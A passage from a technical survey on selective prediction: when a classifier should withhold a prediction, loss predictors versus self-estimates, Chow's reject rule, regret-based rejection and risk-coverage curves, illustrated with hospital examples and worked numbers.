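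Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, study how much this problem harms decisions. They use the term "grouping loss" for the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same stated probability, here 0.04² = 0.0016. They prove that the best decision rule using only the stated probability is to recalibrate it and apply the usual cutoff. Some of the remaining loss would occur even if every patient's true probability were known, and the rest comes from grouping unlike patients together. If a missed death counts as a loss of 15 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, raising the alarm is worthwhile above a 6.25% risk of death. The stated risk is 5%, so nobody gets an alarm. In the second group, this leads to an expected loss of 1.35 per patient, when raising the alarm would have reduced it to 0.91. Recalibration can't remove the difference,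 because the model is already calibrated.

Miscalibration in a small group can go unnoticed. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease model that is calibrated over the general population but not for patients with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect the overall calibration error much. Multicalibration is meant to prevent this by requiring calibration within every group in a specified collection. It protects only those groups, and which groups can be included depends on the available data and computing power.

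### Predicting the loss with a second model

If the self-estimate can be wrong for particular groups, one remedy is to train a second model to predict the first one's loss. Gollakota and colleagues call this second model a loss predictor and ask when it can be more accurate than the self-estimate. They define its advantage as the mean squared error of the self-estimate minus that of the loss predictor, both measured against the actual losses.

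Their answer follows from the gap formula. With an individual outcome *y* in place of *q*, the formula becomes *ℓ*(*y*, *p*) − *H(p)* = (*y* − *p*)*H'(p)*. The self-estimate's error on a patient is therefore the error in the stated probability, multiplied by the slope. Suppose the loss predictor changes the self-estimate by an amount *δ* that depends on the patient. Expanding the squares gives

$$\text{advantage}=2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\,(y-p)\,H'(p)]-\mathbb{E}[\delta^2].$$

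The advantage can be positive only if *δH'(p)* is correlated with *y* − *p*. In that case the loss predictor identifies patients whose stated probabilities are systematically too high or too low, which is a failure of multicalibration. Conversely, anyone who finds such a pattern can reduce the error by shifting the self-estimate slightly in its direction.

Gollakota and colleagues measure multicalibration error as the largest absolute average of (*y* − *p*)*c*, where *c* is any of a collection of weighting functions with values from −1 to 1. They derive the collection from the loss predictors under consideration. For losses between 0 and 1 they prove that

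$$\tfrac12\max(\text{advantage})\;\le\;\text{multicalibration error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\max(\text{advantage})},$$

where the maximum on the right also covers blends of each loss predictor with the self-estimate.

In the example with survival rates of 99% and 91%, the self-estimate of squared loss is 0.0475 for everyone. The true values are 0.0115 and 0.0835, so a loss predictor that outputs them has an advantage of 0.036², or 0.0013. The theorem then places the multicalibration error between 0.0006 and 0.036, so the upper bound is more than 50 times the lower. The theorem establishes that a loss predictor can beat the self-estimate if and only if multicalibration fails in the relevant way, but it relates the size of the advantage to the size of the multicalibration error only roughly.

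What a loss predictor can find depends on what information it receives:

| Loss predictor | Information it receives | What an advantage reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | The stated probability | A failure of ordinary calibration |
| Input-aware | Also the features of the input | A failure of multicalibration |
| Representation-aware | Also the model's internal activations, or outside information | A failure of multicalibration over groups defined with that information |

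A prediction-only loss predictor is useless in the example because every patient has the same stated probability. An input-aware one succeeds if the patient's record shows the patient's group. But the original model had the same record and could have used it to predict survival better.

Gollakota and colleagues conclude from this that if a trained network has one output for the prediction and another for its likely loss, either the loss output adds little to the self-estimate or the prediction could be better. They acknowledge that the loss output may still help during training. A hospital that can't retrain a model it bought may also find a loss predictor useful for deciding which predictions to withhold.

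Loss prediction is more promising when a hospital has information that the model never had. Gollakota and colleagues describe a network trained on data from several hospitals to screen X-rays for a medical condition. A hospital that uses it may have little computing power, but it has doctors' observations and patients' histories. The network could be multicalibrated for very complicated groups defined by the X-ray and still be miscalibrated for a simple group defined by medical history. If the 99% and 91% groups differ only in their history, more training on X-rays will not separate them, but a simple loss predictor that uses the history can.

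A loss predictor can't reveal anything at the one stated probability where *H'(p)* = 0, because the loss there is the same whatever happens and the self-estimate is always exactly right. For log loss and squared loss, this probability is one half. A model that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival always has a squared loss of 0.25, which matches its self-estimate, even if all the patients survive. Gollakota and colleagues suggest checking a model with several losses for which this happens at different probabilities.

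The theorem also assumes that the loss is bounded. Log loss is bounded only if the model's probabilities can't come too close to 0 or 1, so the result doesn't cover the most confident errors without such a restriction.

Unlike loss predictors, the self-estimate can be computed for any proper loss without further training. A hospital's wards, for example, might weigh missed deaths and false alarms differently, and each would otherwise need its own loss predictor. Gollakota and colleagues show how to train a single model whose self-estimates are nearly as good as the best loss predictor in a given collection, for every loss in a family. The family includes only losses that change gradually with the stated probability, so it excludes log loss.

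### Do loss predictors beat the self-estimate in practice?

Gollakota and colleagues tested the correspondence on two public datasets, one on credit card defaults and one on a bank's marketing. They trained six kinds of model and four kinds of input-aware loss predictor, with squared loss as the target. They measured each model's calibration error within 13 subgroups of one dataset and 15 of the other, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. They used the worst subgroup's error as the model's multicalibration error.

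Loss predictors had a larger advantage over models with higher multicalibration error. For the three poorly calibrated models (decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes), the advantage was also larger in the subgroups where calibration was worse. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups. This supports the theory, although the subgroups were chosen in advance and are not the weighting functions in the theorem. It also suggests that a loss predictor may add little to an ordinary well-trained model on small tabular datasets.

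A separate loss predictor can have a larger advantage over a model's stated probabilities on harder tasks. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trained image classifiers on 80% of the training data and used the other 20% to train a small network to predict each classifier's 0-1 loss from its internal features. They tracked this network's advantage from the first round of training onwards. It stayed near zero on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of image. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, it grew substantially for a standard classifier, with or without temperature scaling, which hardly changes how predictions rank. It grew further on photographs of 196 types of car. When the classifier averaged five separately trained networks, the loss predictor had little advantage on any of the three datasets.

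Rabanser and Papernot go too far in concluding that a classifier is effectively optimal at ranking its predictions when the loss predictor can't improve on the classifier's own estimate of its loss. They tried one small loss predictor, and another might have found patterns it missed. A near-zero change in the predictor's advantage since the first round also doesn't mean the advantage itself was near zero.

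### Estimating conditional risk directly

In *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of estimating the conditional risk *r(x)*. One is to train a regression on the model's losses, as a loss predictor does. The other is to substitute estimated probabilities, possibly from a different model, for the true ones in its formula. They prove that the error from this substitution is at most the largest possible loss times the total error in the probabilities.

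They also prove that substitution can do better than regression, but the comparison is uneven. The proof assumes that the probability model can represent the true probabilities, and it uses a classifier so irregular that no continuous regression can match its losses. The experiments are more informative. Vasilyev and colleagues trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10, where its average log loss was 1.30, and estimated its loss on each image in several ways. One estimate used the probabilities of EfficientNet, a stronger network already trained on a different image collection.

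| Estimate of the CNN's loss | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet's probabilities | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| The CNN's own probabilities | 0.96 | 4.06 |
| Regression on the CNN's internal features | 1.09 | 4.07 |
| EfficientNet's probabilities after Platt scaling | 1.71 | 5.13 |
| Regression with a new CNN | 2.36 | 10.86 |
| Regression with a new EfficientNet | 2.77 | 15.10 |

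Platt scaling, a recalibration method, made the estimates much worse. Vasilyev and colleagues suggest that it corrects probabilities for groups of images but distorts them for individual images.

The squared errors are a better guide than the absolute errors, because the estimates are scored against the losses that actually occurred, and absolute error then favours the median loss over the mean. An estimate of zero for every image would have had an absolute error of 1.30, lower than that of half the methods in the table.

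Measured by squared error, regression on the CNN's own features predicted the CNN's loss no better than its self-estimate did. EfficientNet's probabilities did far better, since they contain information that the CNN lacked. Gollakota and colleagues' theory would lead us to expect both results, although it doesn't strictly apply to unbounded log loss. EfficientNet's estimate has limited practical use, however, because computing it for an image requires running EfficientNet on that image, and anyone who has done that could use EfficientNet's prediction instead.

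Regression is more useful when the model predicts a number, such as a building's energy use, and gives no probabilities from which to compute a self-estimate. Vasilyev and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with four penalties for withholding on each, using a random forest to predict a neural network's squared error. The total loss was as low as or lower than that of SelectiveNet, an established method that learns to predict and withhold together, in 27 of the 32 cases, and that of a nearest-neighbour method in 30. Some of these are ties of little interest, as on the concrete-strength data, where both the random forest approach and the nearest-neighbour method had the same total loss, to two decimals, as withholding every prediction.

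A more accurate estimate of conditional risk usually led to a lower total loss, but not always, because an error in the estimate changes the total only if it changes whether the prediction is withheld. Vasilyev and colleagues withheld a prediction by ResNet, a network of intermediate strength, whenever its estimated log loss was above the penalty for withholding. Estimates from ResNet's own probabilities had a mean absolute error of 0.48, and those from the weaker CNN's probabilities had one of 1.48. Yet when the penalty was 0.2, using ResNet's own probabilities gave a total loss of 0.22 per image, which is worse than withholding everything, while using the CNN's gave 0.17. When the penalty was 2, ResNet's own probabilities gave the lower loss, 0.57 compared with 0.88 for the CNN's.

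## When withholding a prediction lowers expected loss

Chow's rule is to withhold a prediction when its conditional risk *r(x)* is above the penalty *c* for withholding, measured on the same scale as the loss, and to keep it otherwise. Chow published the rule in 1957 and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Vasilyev and colleagues applied it when they withheld every prediction whose estimated loss was above the penalty.

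### Why the rule is optimal

Let *S(x)* be 1 if the system keeps its prediction on input *x* and 0 if it withholds. The expected loss on that input is

$$S(x)\,r(x)+(1-S(x))\,c=c+S(x)\,[r(x)-c].$$

Withholding a prediction gives a loss of *c*, and keeping it gives an expected loss of *r(x)*. Withholding therefore lowers expected loss exactly when *r(x)* is greater than *c*. If the two are equal, both decisions are equally good. The decision on one patient doesn't affect the loss from any other, so making the better decision for each patient also gives the lowest average loss.

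The proof holds for any loss function and any model. *r(x)* is the risk of whatever prediction the model makes, even if a better one was available. The cost can also differ between patients, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), which writes it as *c(x)*. For example, a follow-up scan may be more dangerous for frail patients. The hospital then has to compare the risk of each prediction with the cost for that patient, so it can't simply withhold the predictions with the highest risk.

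With 0-1 loss, the risk of predicting the most likely outcome is one minus that outcome's probability, so the rule is to withhold when the largest true probability is below 1 − *c*. With two outcomes, the largest probability is always at least one half, so a hospital that knew the true probabilities would never withhold if *c* were above 0.5.

### How much withholding gains

Under Chow's rule, each input contributes the smaller of *r(x)* and *c*. If the system always predicted, it would contribute *r(x)*. The gain from being able to withhold is therefore

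$$\text{gain}=\mathbb{E}[\max(r(x)-c,\,0)].$$

In the hospital example, the model was wrong for 5% of the 80 patients with confident predictions and 30% of the 20 with uncertain ones. If these rates are the patients' true risks and each withheld prediction adds a loss of 0.1, withholding the uncertain predictions reduces the expected loss by 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.04 per patient, from 0.10 to 0.06. If each withheld prediction instead adds a loss of 0.5, no patient's risk exceeds that loss, so the rule keeps every prediction and the gain is zero. The loss rose to 0.14 in the first section's table because the 20 uncertain predictions were withheld when the rule would have kept them.

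Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases withheld at different thresholds. Let *w(t)* be the share of patients whose risk is above *t*. The smaller of *r(x)* and *c* is the length of the part of the interval from 0 to *c* that lies below *r(x)*. Averaging that length over patients gives

$$\text{total loss}=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt.$$

For the hospital, *w(t)* is 1 up to *t* = 0.05 and 0.2 from there up to 0.3. With a loss of 0.1 per withheld case, the area is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.06, as before. Subtracting the loss from withheld cases, 0.1 × 0.2, leaves 0.04 for errors. This calculation uses no outcomes, so it could help monitor a model after deployment if the true risks were known. If the hospital uses the model's estimates instead, the result is the error rate implied by those estimates, which does not reveal confident errors.

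Many hospitals would find it easier to say how many patients their doctors can review than to state a cost. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) studies this fixed-capacity version for predictions of a number, such as length of stay, under squared loss. The best prediction is the average outcome for patients with the same record, and its conditional risk is the variance of their outcomes. If doctors can review 20% of patients, the best policy is to withhold predictions for the 20% with the highest variance. This is Chow's rule with *c* set to the variance that 20% of patients exceed, assuming risks vary continuously so that ties at the threshold don't matter.

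A practical advantage of fixing the review rate is that only the order of the estimated risks matters, not their scale. Denis and colleagues set the threshold using patients whose outcomes are not yet recorded, and the review rate then misses its target by an amount that shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the number of those patients. This controls the doctors' workload but not the error rate on the kept predictions. Controlling that error rate requires recorded outcomes and the methods described in a later section.

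### What an error in the estimated risk costs

Nobody knows *r(x)*, so a real system compares an estimate, *r̂(x)*, with *c*. When the estimate and the true risk are on the same side of *c*, the decision is right and the estimation error has no effect. When they are on opposite sides, the system makes the wrong decision and loses the difference between *r(x)* and *c*. But *c* then lies between the two, so this difference is no larger than the estimation error. Averaging over inputs gives

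$$\text{excess loss}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|r(x)-c|\;\mathbf{1}\{\text{the decisions differ}\}\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,|\hat r(x)-r(x)|,$$

where **1** is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Withholding by an uncertainty score is therefore close to optimal whenever the score is a good estimate of conditional risk on average.

Take four patients and a withholding cost of 0.1:

| True risk | Estimated risk | Estimation error | Decision | Excess loss |
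|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Withhold (right) | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Keep (wrong) | 0.02 |
| 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 | Withhold (wrong) | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Keep (wrong) | 0.30 |

The average estimation error is 0.19 and the average excess loss is 0.09. Nearly all of the excess comes from the last patient, whose estimated risk is far too low. Wrongly withholding a prediction adds at most *c* of excess loss, when the prediction has no risk, but wrongly keeping one can add as much as the loss function allows, which is unlimited for log loss.

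In the first row, a large estimation error adds no loss, which is how a worse estimate of ResNet's loss could lead to a lower total in the previous section. The average estimation error therefore gives only an upper limit on the loss that estimation errors add.

The limit also overstates the excess loss when few inputs have a risk near *c*. If every estimate is within 0.02 of the truth, decisions based on the estimates can differ from the optimal ones only for patients whose true risk is within 0.02 of the cost. Suppose true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and the cost is 0.1. Only 8% of patients are in that range, and the excess loss for each is at most 0.02, so the average excess loss over all patients is at most 0.0016. Denis and colleagues make a similar assumption about how many inputs lie near the threshold and use it to prove that the excess loss of a nearest-neighbour method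 shrinks faster as the training data grow.

For squared loss, they also give an exact formula for how much a system's loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor using the best possible threshold. Part of this excess comes from wrong decisions about withholding, as above. The rest comes from the model's error in estimating the average outcome on the inputs it keeps, which no change to the withholding rule can remove. They prove that the whole excess tends to zero if the estimates of the average and the variance both converge to the truth.

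A hospital can't easily check whether its estimates are accurate, because it sees one outcome per patient and not the patient's risk. It can more easily check a weaker condition, that patients with the same estimate have an average loss equal to that estimate. If this condition holds, *r̂(x)* can replace *r(x)* in the proof of Chow's rule. Withholding when the estimate is above *c* then minimizes expected loss for any system that can use only the estimate, and the loss is never higher than that of keeping every prediction or withholding every one. A calibrated model with two outcomes meets this condition when it estimates its own risk, as the previous section showed.

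Even with that guarantee, large improvements can be possible. In the previous section's example, a calibrated model gave everyone a 95% chance of survival. If each withheld prediction counts as a loss of 0.25, a system with access to the true risks would lower the average log loss from 0.199 to 0.165.

When the probabilities are wrong in a way that depends on the predicted class, using a separate threshold for each class can reduce the resulting loss. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and withheld cases when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed class-specific thresholds instead. They reported better results with this method on remote-sensing images from several sensors. For example, if a hospital's model predicts with 90% confidence, it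 might be right 90% of the time when it predicts survival but only 70% of the time when it predicts death. If withholding incurs a loss of 0.2 and an error a loss of 1, the hospital should keep the survival predictions and withhold the death predictions, which a single confidence threshold can't do. Separate thresholds work here by partly correcting the miscalibration, so they would have no advantage under 0-1 loss if the probabilities were correct and the loss from withholding were the same for every case.

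### When a missed case costs more than a false alarm

Under 0-1 loss with two outcomes, entropy and conditional risk rank patients in the same order if the probabilities are right. With unequal costs they don't. Consider a screening program in which a missed case of a disease costs 50, a false alarm costs 1 and sending the patient for review costs 0.5. If *p* is the true probability of disease, predicting "healthy" has an expected loss of 50*p* and raising the alarm has one of 1 − *p*. The model makes whichever prediction has the lower expected loss, so

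$$r(x)=\min(50p,\;1-p).$$

The alarm is the better prediction when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. The program should withhold when both predictions have an expected loss above 0.5, which happens when *p* is between 0.01 and 0.5.

| Probability of disease | Best prediction | Conditional risk | Chow's rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Healthy | 0.25 | Keep | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | Alarm | 0.98 | Withhold | 0.10 |
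| 0.10 | Alarm | 0.90 | Withhold | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | Alarm | 0.40 | Keep | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | Alarm | 0.10 | Keep | 0.33 |

The patient with a 0.02 probability of disease has almost the highest possible expected loss. Predicting "healthy" is dangerous, but an alarm will probably be false. For the patient with a 0.6 probability, an alarm is a good choice because a false alarm has a loss of only 1.

An entropy threshold of 0.5 withholds predictions between about 0.2 and 0.8, so it wrongly keeps the patient at 0.02 and wrongly withholds the one at 0.6. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this. Entropy is symmetric around one half, so a threshold low enough to withhold the patient at 0.02 also withholds everyone between 0.02 and 0.98. The largest class probability has the same problem because it ranks patients in the same order. Variance across sampled models doesn't help much either. When the average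 prediction is 0.02, the inequality in the second section limits the variance to 0.0196, so any higher threshold keeps the patient however much the models disagree.

Suppose that of 100 patients, 50 have a probability of disease of 0.005, 30 of 0.02 and 20 of 0.6. Keeping every prediction gives a total expected loss of 49.9. Chow's rule lowers it to 35.5, while the entropy threshold of 0.5 raises it to 51.9. Lowering the threshold enough to also withhold predictions for the patients at 0.02 reduces the loss to 37.5, which is still higher than under Chow's rule. The difference would grow if more patients had probabilities between 0.5 and 0.98.

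More generally, if a missed case costs *a* and a false alarm costs *b*, the program should withhold when

$$\frac{c}{a}<p<1-\frac{c}{b}.$$

No probability satisfies this if *c* is at least *ab*/(*a* + *b*). In the example, that limit is 0.98, so the program should never send anyone for a review that costs more than that.

Unequal losses also change where the probabilities need to be accurate. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5% to a patient whose true probability is 2%, it predicts "healthy" and estimates the risk as 0.25, when the actual risk is 1. It keeps the prediction, although a review would have lowered the expected loss by 0.5. For a patient at 60%, the same error of 1.5 percentage points changes the risk by 0.015 and doesn't affect the decision. So a model whose probabilities have a small average error can still lead to bad decisions if the errors are concentrated among low-risk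 patients, who are usually the majority in screening.

The program doesn't need accurate probabilities everywhere, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of each cutoff the probability falls. At a cost of 0.2 under 0-1 loss, the rule accepts any prediction with a probability above 0.8, so it doesn't matter whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The screening program could train one classifier to decide whether the probability is above 1%, weighting missed cases 99 times as heavily as false alarms, and another to decide whether it is above 50%, weighting them equally. But if the cost of a review changes, both cutoffs change and the program has to train new classifiers, whereas with good probabilities it would only have to update the cutoffs.

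### Minimizing loss or minimizing regret

Chow's rule uses the whole conditional risk, including the part due to noise in the outcome. Under log loss, this risk is the entropy of the true probabilities plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is the regret, the only part of the risk that better knowledge could remove. It is 0.154 in the earlier example of a model that stated 90% when the truth was 70%. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates Chow's rule in terms of the KL divergence.

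Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, work out what a system should do if only the regret matters. In their Bayesian setting, an unknown parameter *θ* determines the true distribution, and the training data leave a posterior distribution over *θ*. The model makes the prediction *H(x)* with the lowest expected loss under that posterior. Someone who knew *θ* would make the prediction *h(x, θ)*. Averaging over both *θ* and the outcome *y*, they define

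$$T(x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,H(x))],\qquad G(x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,H(x))-\ell(y,h(x,\theta))].$$

*T(x)* is the total uncertainty, and *G(x)* is the conditional regret, which serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Their difference, *A(x)*, is the loss that even someone who knew *θ* would expect, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty.

A system minimizes expected loss if it withholds when *T(x)* is above *ε*, the penalty for withholding. This is Chow's rule, with the model's average beliefs in place of the true probabilities. Franc and Paplham's theorem uses a different objective, in which a kept prediction incurs its regret and a withheld one incurs a penalty *δ*. The best system for that objective withholds when *G(x)* is above *δ*.

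The proof has two steps. First, the loss of *h(x, θ)* doesn't depend on what the model predicts, so subtracting it leaves *H(x)* as the best prediction. Second, given that prediction, an input contributes *G(x)* if the system predicts and *δ* if it withholds, so the system should choose the smaller, as in the proof of Chow's rule.

For log loss, *G(x)* is the disagreement measure from the first section, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy. For squared loss, it is the variance, across the sampled models, of each model's average prediction. The theorem gives these familiar scores a precise purpose. For 0-1 loss, *G(x)* is the average of the sampled models' largest probabilities minus the largest probability in their average prediction. Patients A and B both had an average risk of death of 40%, so *T(x)* is 0.4 for each. *G(x)* is zero for A, whose sampled predictions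 ran from 38% to 42%, because all five models predict survival, so learning which one was right wouldn't change the prediction. For B, whose predictions ran from 10% to 70%, *G(x)* is 0.76 − 0.60 = 0.16.

Regret depends on the loss as well as on the models' disagreement. Under the screening program's costs, raising the alarm is the better prediction for B according to all five models, because even 10% is well above the 2% threshold. *G(x)* is then zero, and learning more about *θ* would not change what the program does. The total-uncertainty rule still sends B for review, because *T(x)* is 0.6 and the review cost is 0.5.

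Franc and Paplham illustrate the two rules with a linear regression. The inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the average outcome is 0.5*x* + 1. The noise has a variance of

$$v(x)=0.1+0.04(x+8)^2,$$

which increases with *x* over the range where nearly all the inputs lie. The model knows *v(x)* but has to learn the line's slope and intercept from ten examples. Under squared loss,

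$$A(x)=v(x),\qquad G(x)=\mathbf{x}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{x},\qquad T(x)=A(x)+G(x),$$

where **x** is the pair (*x*, 1) and Σ is the posterior covariance of the slope and intercept. *G(x)* is the variance of the line's height at *x*, so it grows quickly away from the training data.

To put numbers on this, suppose that five of the ten examples are at *x* = −1 and five at *x* = 1, and that the model starts with no preference among lines. With a withholding cost of 3 for total uncertainty and 1 for regret, the two rules give:

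| *x* | Noise *A(x)* | Regret *G(x)* | Total *T(x)* | Total-uncertainty rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.46 | 6.38 | 6.84 | Withhold | Withhold |
| −2 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 2.63 | Keep | Withhold |
| 0 | 2.66 | 0.27 | 2.93 | Keep | Keep |
| 1 | 3.34 | 0.67 | 4.01 | Withhold | Keep |

At −5 the outcome has little noise, so someone who knew the line could predict it well, but the model is extrapolating far from its data. At 1 the model has plenty of data and predicts almost as well as possible, but the outcome is so noisy that the prediction is likely to be far off. At −2 the model's estimate of the line is less certain than at 1, but the lower noise keeps the total below 3.

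### Which objective suits which situation

Which measure of uncertainty the system should use depends on what happens to a withheld case. If withholding adds the same loss whatever the reason for the doubt, the system should use total uncertainty. For example, a laboratory test that settles the diagnosis removes both the noise and the model uncertainty, so patients A and B would benefit from it equally.

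The regret rule suits a fallback that has more accurate probabilities than the model but can't remove the noise. Suppose withheld patients go to a specialist who knows the true probabilities but not the outcomes, and that asking the specialist adds *δ* to the expected loss, making it *A(x)* + *δ*. By Chow's rule with a withholding loss that varies between patients, the hospital should withhold when *T(x)* is above *A(x)* + *δ*, or equivalently when *G(x)* is above *δ*. The regret rule therefore also minimizes expected loss with this fallback. Under 0-1 loss with *δ* = 0.1, the hospital should send B to the specialist but not A, since the specialist would also predict survival for A and be wrong four times in ten.

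The regret rule is exact only for an ideal specialist who knows the true probabilities. Real doctors don't know them, and their errors vary from case to case, and deferral has to account for both. The rule is also a poor choice when nobody will review the withheld cases and the only goal is to avoid large losses, because it keeps even predictions that are certain to be unreliable, as long as nobody could have made better ones.

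More data reduces regret, but a high regret on one image doesn't mean that labelling it will improve predictions on others. Paplhám and colleagues tested regret as a way to choose which images to label next, using collections in which several people had labelled each image, so that the spread of their labels could stand in for the true probabilities. On most of these collections, choosing images by the model's true regret worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse, and choosing by the entropy of the model's predictions generally worked better.

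### How much the choice matters in practice

Franc and Paplham compared the rules on simulated data, replacing the line with a cubic curve and averaging over 3,000 trials. They measured the average regret of the kept predictions over all levels of coverage. The regret rule had the lowest regret for every size of training set. With few examples, the total-uncertainty rule did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. With more examples, noise made up most of the total uncertainty, and the gap in regret between the two rules widened.

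This result confirms the theory more than it tests it. The model was built with the correct noise and form of the curve, and its posterior could be computed exactly, so the theorem already implied that the regret rule would do best on regret. If the measure had been average loss, the total-uncertainty rule would have done best for the same reason. Franc and Paplham leave for future work real tasks, where the posterior has to be approximated.

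Paplhám and colleagues extended the theory to systems that have to limit both risk and regret. They proved that the system with the highest coverage withholds when

$$(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda G(x)$$

is above a threshold, where *A(x)* and *G(x)* are now the true values and *λ* is between one half and one. A limit on risk puts equal weight on noise and regret, since risk is their sum, and a limit on regret adds weight to regret alone. Regret therefore never has the smaller weight. At *λ* = ½ the rule is the same as Chow's, and at *λ* = 1 it uses only regret.

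On real images, the choice between risk and regret as the objective often made little difference. For CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 images, the rank correlation between true risk and true regret was 0.99, so a score that was good for one objective was good for the other. Risk and regret differed more when the researchers trained networks on the full spread of human labels instead of one label per image. Across the collections with reliable results, regret fell from a median of 59% of risk to 37%, and its correlation with risk fell from 0.95 to 0.76.

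On two collections where risk and regret clearly differed, current methods gained little from estimating noise and regret separately. Paplhám and colleagues scored each method by its distance from the optimal trade-offs, with 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. They let each method combine its two estimates using the weights that worked best on the test data. The typical distance was still 0.40 on one collection and 0.28 on the other, only 4% and 9% smaller than with the better single estimate. For now, a hospital applying the regret rule is limited more by the quality of its estimates than by the theory.

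## How well an uncertainty score separates errors from correct predictions

At a fixed coverage, an uncertainty score affects accuracy only through how it ranks the inputs. Suppose a hospital's model is right about 90 of 100 patients and doctors can review 20. If the 20 most uncertain predictions include all 10 errors, the remaining 80 are all correct. If the score ranks patients at random, the hospital withholds two errors on average and accuracy stays at 90%. The score in the first section's example put 6 of the 10 errors among the 20, so 76 of the remaining 80 predictions were correct, or 95%.

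### Risk-coverage curves

The risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage, from keeping all the predictions to keeping hardly any. (Some researchers plot accuracy instead, which turns the curve upside down.) The ideal curve belongs to a score that ranks every wrong prediction as more uncertain than every correct one. If the model's overall accuracy is *a*, the ideal accuracy at coverage *c* is

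$$\overline{\text{acc}}(c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c>a.\end{cases}$$

The ideal accuracy for the hospital's model is 100% at 80% coverage. At 95% coverage, the hospital can withhold only 5 of the 10 errors, so it is 90/95, or 94.7%.

A popular summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it by sorting the predictions from most to least confident, finding the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on, and averaging these rates. An error near the confident end raises almost all of them. With 100 predictions, an error on the most confident one adds 0.052 to the area and an error on the least confident one adds 0.0001. A few confident errors can therefore largely determine the result, mostly by raising error rates at coverages too low for a hospital to use.

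*ShiftGuard* (2026) also reports the error AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The error AUROC can be a poor guide to accuracy at a particular coverage. Suppose 5 of the hospital's 10 errors are its most uncertain predictions and the other 5 are its most confident. The error AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, but accuracy at 95% coverage is 94.7%, the highest possible at that coverage. At 5% coverage, every kept prediction is wrong.

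### When a stricter threshold raises accuracy

In the last example, withholding the first five predictions raises accuracy and withholding any more lowers it. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition for accuracy never to fall as the threshold gets stricter. Let *s* be the model's confidence in a prediction. For any two thresholds *a* < *b*, the predictions between them must be no more accurate than those above them:

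$$\mathbb{P}(\text{correct}\mid a\le s<b)\;\le\;\mathbb{P}(\text{correct}\mid s\ge b).$$

The proof takes one line. The predictions with confidence of at least *a* are those in the band from *a* to *b* and those above it, so if the band has accuracy *B* and makes up a share *w* of them, then

$$\text{acc}(a)=wB+(1-w)\,\text{acc}(b).$$

This is a weighted average of *B* and acc(*b*). Raising the threshold from *a* to *b* therefore lowers accuracy exactly when *B* is greater than acc(*b*).

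Here is a violation with 100 patients:

| Confidence | Patients | Correct | Accuracy in the band | Accuracy of this band and all above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 85% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 50 | 47 | 94% | 91.4% |
| 0.9 or more | 20 | 17 | 85% | 85% |

A threshold of 0.7 raises accuracy from 85% to 91.4%, but a threshold of 0.9 brings it back to 85%, so the hospital withholds 80 predictions without improving accuracy.

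The condition is much weaker than requiring the score to rank every input correctly. Doku notes that it can hold when the score ranks some inputs wrongly, but gives only the case where those inputs have probability zero. It can also hold when the ranking errors are much larger. Suppose the model is right for 21 of its 30 least confident predictions (70%), 12 of the next 20 (60%) and 48 of the 50 most confident (96%). Accuracy on the remaining predictions rises from 81% to 85.7% to 96% as the hospital withholds the first group and then the second, even though the second group is less accurate and should be withheld first. If doctors can review only 20 patients, withholding 20 predictions from the first group gives an accuracy of about 84%, while withholding the second group gives 86%.

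A steadily rising curve can also be far from the ideal one. Doku tested a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays from the MIMIC-IV dataset to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose at every threshold, from 34.8% for all stays to 64.3% at 23% coverage, 86.4% at 8% and 98.6% at 0.9%. A perfect ranking would have reached 100% accuracy at 23% coverage, because 34.8% of all predictions were correct. The check for violations could have missed some within the lowest of its five confidence bands, which contained more than half of the stays.

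Some violations come from a poor score and are easy to fix. Using advertising data from the company Criteo, Doku first scored browsing sessions with hand-picked weights to predict which would end in a sale. Low-confidence sessions ended in a sale more often than medium-confidence ones (9.31% against 6.92%). With a logistic regression on the same features, the sale rate rose with confidence as it should, from 4.79% (low) to 7.56% (medium) and 14.48% (high).

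### What separates a real curve from the ideal one

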